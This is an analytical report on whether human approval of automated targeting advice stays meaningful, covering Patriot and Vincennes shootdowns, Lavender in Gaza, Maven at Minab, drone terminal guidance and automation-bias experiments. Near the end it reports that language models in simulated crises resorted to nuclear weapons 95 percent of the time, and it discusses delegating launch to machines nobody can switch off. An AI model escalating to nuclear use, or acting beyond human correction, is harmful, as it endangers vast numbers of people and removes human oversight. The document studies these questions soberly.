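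But to achieve this, the officers have to approve 5,400 recommendations without reading them. A commander who insisted on equal attention to every target would follow the purpose of the rule more closely but kill more people by mistake. It may be better to send the officers fewer recommendations, but then some real launchers would not be attacked.

For an advisory system to enlarge human judgment, several conditions have to hold:

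- Commanders use the time it saves on the decisions people already face, and not on more decisions or a shorter deadline.
- Its stated doubts match its actual errors.
- The person can consult at least one source that the software has not processed, and still knows how to read it.
- Refusing takes no more effort than approving, and the options include waiting and doing nothing.
- Someone tests the reviewers with planted errors, and reduces the volume if they stop catching them.

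The condition on time is probably the hardest to meet in a war, because the enemy may be using similar software to move faster. Admiral Correll wants AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, and a commander who wants that advantage will be tempted to use all the time it saves to act sooner.

Testing is also a problem for nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says no current model or simulation can capture the whole system during a real crisis, and it describes exercises as crucial but insufficient. An exercise can show whether officers reject a planted false warning when they know no missiles are coming, but they might behave differently if they believed the attack was real.

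## What happened to human approval in systems already used in war?

Decades before today's AI tools, air defence crews were firing at targets that computers had classified as threats, and some shot down the wrong aircraft. Official inquiries reconstructed several of these cases in detail. Unlike exercises, the cases show what people did when they believed an attack was real. The evidence from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine is much thinner.

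### One minute to identify a Tornado

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, so the human is only "on the loop". The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit.

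Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. The formal rule was that such systems must stay under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined this, and that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

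In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

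The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. Most of what went wrong had happened before they looked at the screen:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could match them.
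- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

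According to the British account, a human decided to take this shot. But the crew were not much better able to check the target than the person at the fire button. Their only check was the query, which depended on the transponder that had failed. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed, but the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system.

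### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left the Patriot units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This restored human approval on paper, since the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Some days later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only meant to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor searched for one with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot. (Other official accounts say the software mistook the jet itself for a missile.)

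This failure is stranger than the first because the officer gave the order that released the missile without knowing it would do so. He either never knew or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he could still have aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley thinks that reasoning was hindsight.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This returned the decision to humans but more or less took the Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

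### What the inquiries found

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the invasion. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered how often friendly aircraft were exposed to Patriot units. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and each could pass several of the roughly 60 units.

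The two figures are consistent. If the system mistakes one in every 20,000 friendly flights for a missile, it will classify nearly everything in the sky correctly, but over 41,000 flights it will still produce about two false missiles. With only nine real missiles, two of the eleven on the screens would be mistakes. A crew deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire needs to know how often such recommendations are right, which the software's overall accuracy does not measure.

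The Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which the crews were not facing. It recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" in training and called the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed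 to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. He also doubts that better training would fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute.

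There is also a case for the automation. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Crews who doubted every alert might have let a missile through.

The evidence here is about as strong as any available for a weapon used in combat. British investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries, and the American inquiries mostly reached the same conclusions. But the full American reports are classified, and the Board admits that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

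### The Vincennes, where the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the world's most advanced air defence system, but people made every decision that mattered. The Navy had never claimed that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and left that to human judgment. The rules of engagement let a captain fire first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent.

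The radar data were accurate. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis performed as designed. The crew went wrong in how they read it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives the sequence:

1. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter still on the ground, and attached it to the airliner that had just taken off from the same airport.
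2. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable in the dark control room and failed to find it, partly because it was 27 minutes late.
3. Captain William Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The computer had meanwhile renumbered the airliner as 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier.
4. The answer was that 4474 was descending. It was true, but about the wrong aircraft. The airliner was still climbing.

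The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its two guns had jammed. Rogers had less than five minutes between hearing of the aircraft and firing.

The investigators could not reconcile the wrong altitude with the recorded data. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines the mix-up of track numbers as one possible explanation, while Cox presents it as fact. How much the wrong altitude mattered is also uncertain. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at a ship in a gunfight and did not answer warnings. If Crowe was right, the misreadings made the decision easier but did not cause it.

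The frigate USS *Sides* was nearby and had no Aegis. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the contact was climbing and giving off none of an F-14's emissions, and concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture. People ignored a good machine in this case, but Carlson's trust in that machine also kept his correct judgment from reaching the captain of the *Vincennes*.

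The system's design was also partly to blame. The computer changed the track number without Rogers knowing, and the big screens did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended adding that information to the screens.

The recorded radar data are strong evidence of what the ship's systems showed, but the evidence about why the crew believed otherwise is weaker. The Navy was also investigating itself, and the first public version of its report left out that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters. Crowe initially told the press that it had not.

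### Did air defence lower the accepted standard?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that governments accepted a smaller human role after cases like these. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft: Aegis, the Patriot, the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor-M1 that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

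Their argument is about practice more than law. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems. As designers handed more and more tasks to the computer, the operator's work changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Armed forces got used to this level of human control, and it became an unspoken norm without any government declaring it acceptable, while diplomats in Geneva were still debating what the norm should be. When something went wrong, officials tended to blame human error and leave the division of work between people and machine unchanged.

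Bode and Watts argue that human control over an attack is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surroundings, and can question the system's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions.

The American weapons directive, with its widening exemption for supervised defensive systems, fits that account, but parts of the Patriot's history don't. After 2003 the Army began training crews to recognize that the system can be wrong and to query it, and added oversight to the firing process. In 2017 the Air Force still kept the authority to fire Patriots. So the accepted human role can also grow, at least when a system has killed people on its own side.

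Bode and Watts's method also has limits. Their catalogue of features shows what systems can do, but not how often operators overrule them, and their four detailed cases are all disasters. If crews routinely catch false tracks, nobody writes a report about it. Bode and Watts make a good case that the operator's role shrank, but a weaker one that governments came to regard the smaller role as the right standard for other weapons.

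### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has used two data tools in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use, while the Lavender tool concerns people. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, revealed the Lavender tool to the public, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

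According to these officers, as Fortune (2024) summarises their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and there were as many as 37,000 of them at one point. Intelligence staff knew the tool was right about 90 percent of the time.

Humans still formally approved targets, but their review became less thorough. Before the war, sources told the Guardian, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Early in the war, according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why someone was on them or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Another,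 quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, described having "zero added-value as a human" and only stamping the targets.

Some arithmetic shows what these numbers would mean. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Checking for a male voice or face would catch the women among them and no one else. A civil defence worker whose habits resembled a militant's would pass, and Fortune notes that the data used to train the tool included some civil defence workers. (The list was a pool of potential targets and its size changed over time, so neither figure says how many people the army attacked.)

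If the officers are right, human approval had almost no substance, but this isn't a clear case of software taking over. The officers describe constant pressure from above for more targets, and somebody senior must have dropped the requirement to look at the evidence. That person decided how much checking was enough before killing someone. The decision covered the whole list, so the officer who approved each name had little left to add. One officer, who had lost people on 7 October, found this a relief: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

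### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denies most of this. It wrote to the Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that Israel uses no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist.

A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. An analyst looks at what the tools suggest, examines the basis for it independently and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target.
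2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after staff have weighed the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular strike.

The rules forbid using either tool as the sole basis for identifying a target, or striking a whole category of targets without assessing each one.

If officers follow this procedure, it is a stronger reservation than the American weapons directive contains. It requires a person at three steps and specifies what at least the first of them must do. But the military's account describes what the regulations require, and gives no figures for how long analysts take, how often they reject a suggestion or how often the tools are wrong. The officers' account and the military's could both be true if the procedure was as the military describes but people under pressure stopped following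 it.

The two accounts of Lavender can't both be right, because a database that stores intelligence on known operatives is different from a tool that scores the whole population. The military's descriptions have also varied. In its statement, it said that the tools do not generate targets on their own, but in 2025 it told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

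*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that a hurried review would probably come from a mix of automation bias, pressure for numbers and tired analysts. It adds that even the more modest tools the military describes could introduce errors, so analysts would still need to understand how the tools work.

### What later work has confirmed

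Later reporting supports the general picture of speed and volume better than it supports the figures on Lavender. In the NZ Herald's version of a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, two people familiar with the operation said that Habsora quickly refilled the list of targets, which let the bombing continue without a pause. In earlier wars the Israeli air force would run out of known targets after a few weeks, as RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains, and this shortage had unintentionally limited the bombing.

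The Post's account also partly backs the military. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same investigation, a senior officer added recommendations to the target bank only if they had passed an analyst's vetting. But the investigation also found that software helped to estimate, from drone footage and smartphone data, how many civilians a raid might harm. If the same officers relied on software for both the target and the likely number of dead, then machines had processed nearly all the information they had.

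In +972 in November 2026, Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* argues that the software gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". According to a Turkish summary, Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the military had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By day 35 the military had announced that it had struck 15,000 targets, about 430 a day and roughly three times the daily rate of the 2014 war.

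If that exchange took place as described, the leadership already wanted the volume, and the software supplied it. In that case, approval served mainly to document and sign off each strike. That would be a different problem from automation bias, and training officers to be more sceptical would not fix it.

Nobody outside the Israeli military has confirmed the 20 seconds, the 90 percent or the 37,000. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates the law of war. That conclusion depends on what officers did with the tool, which is disputed. Several officers' accounts agree with one another and with the pace of the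 bombing, so it seems likely that review was often cursory, but it is unknown how often, or for how long into the war.

### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, an American targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combines data from many sources and helps staff find and process targets. American policy left the decision on each strike to commanders, and the 2024 framework, still in force at the time, required trained staff to oversee any AI estimate of civilian casualties.

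A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each target, because many people work at once and staffs prepare many targets before a war begins. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, for instance, that the attack on Iran's top leaders was part of a war plan that senior Israeli and American officers had worked out in extensive consultations. New intelligence about a meeting still changed the timing at the last minute. The pace is evidence that reviewers were under pressure, but not of how they responded to it.

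One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials offer three different explanations, which Newsweek also describes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

| Explanation | What would have gone wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Reviewers checked the file, but the file was wrong | The date of the newest image or report in it |
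| Ignored warnings | Somebody knew or suspected, and it made no difference | Whether the warning reached the person who approved the strike |
| Over-reliance on AI | Reviewers skipped a check because the software seemed to have made it | Logs of who opened the file, for how long, and what they looked at |

Outdated intelligence has killed civilians in wars without any AI, so an error of this kind would not by itself show that human approval had become a formality. The three causes could also have combined. Software can present an old record in the same format as a fresh one, and an officer with a long queue is less likely to check the record's age or stop for a warning.

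Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. That may be true, but the third explanation would still be possible, because people can use a working tool without enough care. Aegis also performed as designed in 1988.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although the Pentagon had rejected the company's terms the day before the war began. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Until it does, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether a person examined this target properly or whether Maven had any role in choosing it.

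### Drones that finish the attack alone

Russia and Ukraine both use large numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer over a video link. Both sides jam those links, and a drone often loses its signal in the last stretch of the flight, when it drops low behind trees and buildings. One answer is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the target's image and steers the drone into the target, even if the link drops.

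The human decision in this case comes when the pilot marks the target. The pilot has looked at a particular vehicle and chosen it, which is more than the Tornado crew could do. In American terms, the drone is semi-autonomous. But the pilot loses the chance to change their mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds and the last two kilometres in 72. If the link fails at the start of that run and an ambulance stops beside the vehicle, nobody can call the drone off. Soldiers accept the same limit when they fire a shell or a homing missile, so the approval is still meaningful as long as the time between marking and impact stays short.

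If the drone loses sight of the marked vehicle in smoke and then selects the nearest thing that resembles it, it becomes a different weapon, because the pilot approved an attack on one truck and the software selected another. When a drone flies to an area without a communications link and searches for anything on a target list, the human decision comes earlier, at launch, as with the loitering munition discussed earlier.

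From outside, these designs can be hard to tell apart. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that people usually approve the attacks of loitering munitions, but some of these weapons appear able to use force without human intervention. The difference may be one software setting. Most public information comes from manufacturers, who like to advertise autonomy, and from military units, which publish videos of their successes. A video of a hit doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. When a drone uses simple terminal guidance, it is fairly clear at what point a person makes the decision, but it is unclear how often either side lets its drones operate with more autonomy than that.

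### The cases compared

| Case | What the person did | Judgment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Fired on the software's classification after one failed check | Approval hollowed out | Strong |
| F-18, 2003 | Readied a launcher, which fired by itself | Approval hollowed out, and a misunderstood order | Fairly strong |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Misread accurate data in a battle | Mostly human error, with poor displays | Strong on the data, weaker on the reasons |
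| Lavender, 2023 onwards | Reportedly checked for 20 seconds that the target was a man | Probably hollowed out, by policy | Several unnamed officers against an official denial |
| Minab, 2026 | Unknown | Cannot be judged | Press reports, with no published findings |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Picks the target before the link fails | Approval intact in the simple version; the rest cannot be judged | Manufacturers and military units |

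Lack of time explains only part of this. The Patriot crew had a minute and could not have had much more, since a real missile would have arrived. An engineer might have helped them with narrower criteria and a working radio. The officers in Gaza were mostly dealing with people who posed no immediate danger to them, and they could have looked at the raw intelligence if their superiors had wanted them to and had been willing to strike fewer targets.

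The *Vincennes* case shows that a larger human role does not prevent every error. People misidentified that aircraft despite having good data. A program that did not label climbing aircraft as attackers might have made Rogers hesitate. More human involvement would have helped the Tornado crew only if the people involved had also had more information.

The quality of the evidence also depends on what the force that fired has disclosed. The fullest account covers the deaths of two British airmen, killed by an ally that shared its records with the British investigators. The downing of the Iranian airliner was a public disaster that Washington had to explain, but its explanation left out where the ship had been. In Gaza and at Minab, the force that carried out the strikes also holds the logs.

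## What do experiments show about people who approve a machine's advice?

In experiments, researchers plant the errors in the machine's advice, so unlike in Gaza or at Minab, they know how often the advice was wrong and can count how often people noticed. The results only partly support the fear that people will approve whatever a computer recommends. In two recent studies, military participants gave the machine's advice less weight than many people who debate automation bias assume.

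Some of the older evidence for that fear comes from civilian work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two of the findings. In 1999 researchers showed that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

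### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and found out each time whether they were right.
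3. They identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.
4. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.
5. They kept their first answer or changed it.

People changed 23 percent of their answers after getting advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. Those with the least background changed 20 percent of their answers, those with a little more changed 25 percent, the highest rate, and those with the most changed 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, an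 officer could rely on AI more after a short introductory course than after no course.

The differences are small, though, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Half of the advice was right, so the best-informed people might have been ignoring good advice as well as bad. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

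### Are future officers more careful?

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

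| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong AI answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows measure nearly the same behaviour. The second is a share of all the rounds analysed, including those where the advice was right. The third counts only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusts for practice score, age, sex and views of AI. It better shows how often people accept a wrong recommendation. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often.

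The last row seems to show that both groups were far too suspicious, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice, but the counts may include the wrong rounds. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about four of every nine, or roughly 524. The analysis covers 516, almost all of them. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but with random advice and two possible answers, the AI should contradict the participant only about half the time. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who had the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice.

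If so, the 44 percent is weak evidence about distrust. It also can't measure real control in the sense described earlier, because that requires knowing how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their figure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from people's confidence in their first answers.

The result on wrong advice looks more solid, but the reason for it is uncertain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education helped. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, came from one country instead of nine, and took the survey three years later, when people had more experience with AI. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Fewer than half of the cadets invited by the course director completed the survey, in return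 for a tiny course bonus.

### When people distrust the machine

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it. In an air strike, this could mean ignoring a correct warning that a building is full of civilians.

The largest recent military study found aversion to a machine's advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel (reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). The researchers built a close replica of a targeting system in real use and asked participants to judge proposed strikes.

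*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

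This is important evidence because the participants belonged to a military that uses such tools. But the main comparison is between human and machine advice, and people can prefer human advice without checking either carefully. If officers approved a hypothetical 80 percent of the machine's bad targets and 90 percent of the human analysts' bad targets, they would show algorithm aversion and still approve most of the errors. A reader who summarised the paper's tables in the comments on Schneier on Security adds that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. That has nothing to do with trust in software, and requiring human approval would not correct it.

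In an Australian experiment, people hardly seemed to use the machine's input. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers, seen through the sight of a simulated remote-controlled gun. The cadet had to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent and otherwise hold fire. Some films had labels like those an object-recognition program produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

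The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In the clearer footage of one setting, the published coefficients imply that cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented this mistake, but the analysis doesn't test separately whether labels helped in those films.

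Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them altogether. The study had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

Research on attitudes has included officers of higher rank. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that US service members doubted the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment on trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, the officers judged hypothetical cases whose features varied at random, so the researcher could tell which features affected their answers. This method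 can show what makes officers say they trust a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

None of these experiments had a commander weigh a language model's advice in a crisis. Researchers have instead had the models play the leaders. In simulated crises run at King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, AI Frontiers reports. That result is a reason to be wary of their advice on escalation, although a model may behave differently when advising a president than when playing one. It does not show whether a human leader would accept the advice.

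### Which remedies help?

To make reviewers more careful, designers have proposed remedies such as explanations and "cognitive forcing functions", which prompt people to think about a recommendation before accepting it (*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, 2026). The military experiments rarely measured a remedy's effect on both how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

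| Remedy | What happened | Did people reject more wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| More detail about the recommendation | Israeli personnel became as willing to approve the system's strikes as human analysts' | Unclear, because the result concerns approvals |
| Describing the adviser as well tested | West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often | No evidence, because the description had no connection with accuracy |
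| A warning that the AI makes mistakes | Australian cadets seemed to ignore the labels | Possibly, but they seemed to ignore right labels too |
| Military education | West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians | Yes, but education may not be the cause |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Everyone in the aircraft studies did this | No comparison group |
| A forced delay or a second reviewer | Neither was part of these experiments | Unknown |

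Education has the best result in the table, but that result comes from comparing two groups, not from testing a course. A proper test would randomly assign half the cadets to a course. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases where the machine is known to be wrong. It also recommends that overriding the machine should not harm anyone's career in organisations that measure people by how much they process.

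The extra explanatory detail made Israeli personnel trust the machine more, which is an improvement only if its recommendations were sound. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but people can also approve a bad target because the explanation is persuasive. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

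A confidence display could help if its numbers matched the system's real accuracy. The aircraft studies tested only a general statement about how much testing the adviser had undergone. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as "well tested" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this difference as sensible calibration, and with a real system it might be. But in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often, and the cadets had no way to check the claim they were trusting.

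Participants in the aircraft studies committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have affected the results because people are often reluctant to change their minds. Officers who review a list of recommended targets see the machine's answer first, so they may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did. Nobody can tell from these studies, because no group saw the advice first.

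It is also unclear whether a forced delay would do more than slow people down. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

Requiring a second reviewer's approval would let through less wrong advice but also block more sound advice. If one civilian follows wrong advice 18 percent of the time, two who judge independently would both follow it about 3 percent of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the two would tend to make mistakes on the same images. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 percent of sound recommendations, the pair would reject up to 36 percent of them.

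### Could a state gain from giving up control?

All these remedies assume that a government wants a person to keep real control, but it might have a reason not to. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The target can expect the leader to back down at the last moment. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can't back down so easily, which might make the threat more convincing.

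Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer will carry out its instructions however terrible the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to take them into account. If the other side believes this and gives way, the computer never has to launch anything.

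There are several objections to this logic:

- People still have to build the machine, switch it on and leave it on. If the leader can switch it off, the target has a reason to doubt the threat again. If nobody can, then nobody can correct a mistake either.
- The target has to believe that the system is really on. A government could be bluffing.
- The machine has to recognise when the other side has crossed the line. A false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.
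- Both sides can throw away the steering wheel.

The Soviet Perimeter system was for retaliation, and some American writers want a similar system for the United States. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises the concern that a state could use automation to get away with aggression.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to find out whether such a threat would work. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders.

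| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make accidental nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

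In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the ordinary one. The first version of the text stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed those words for the later experiments because a real system might have an override.

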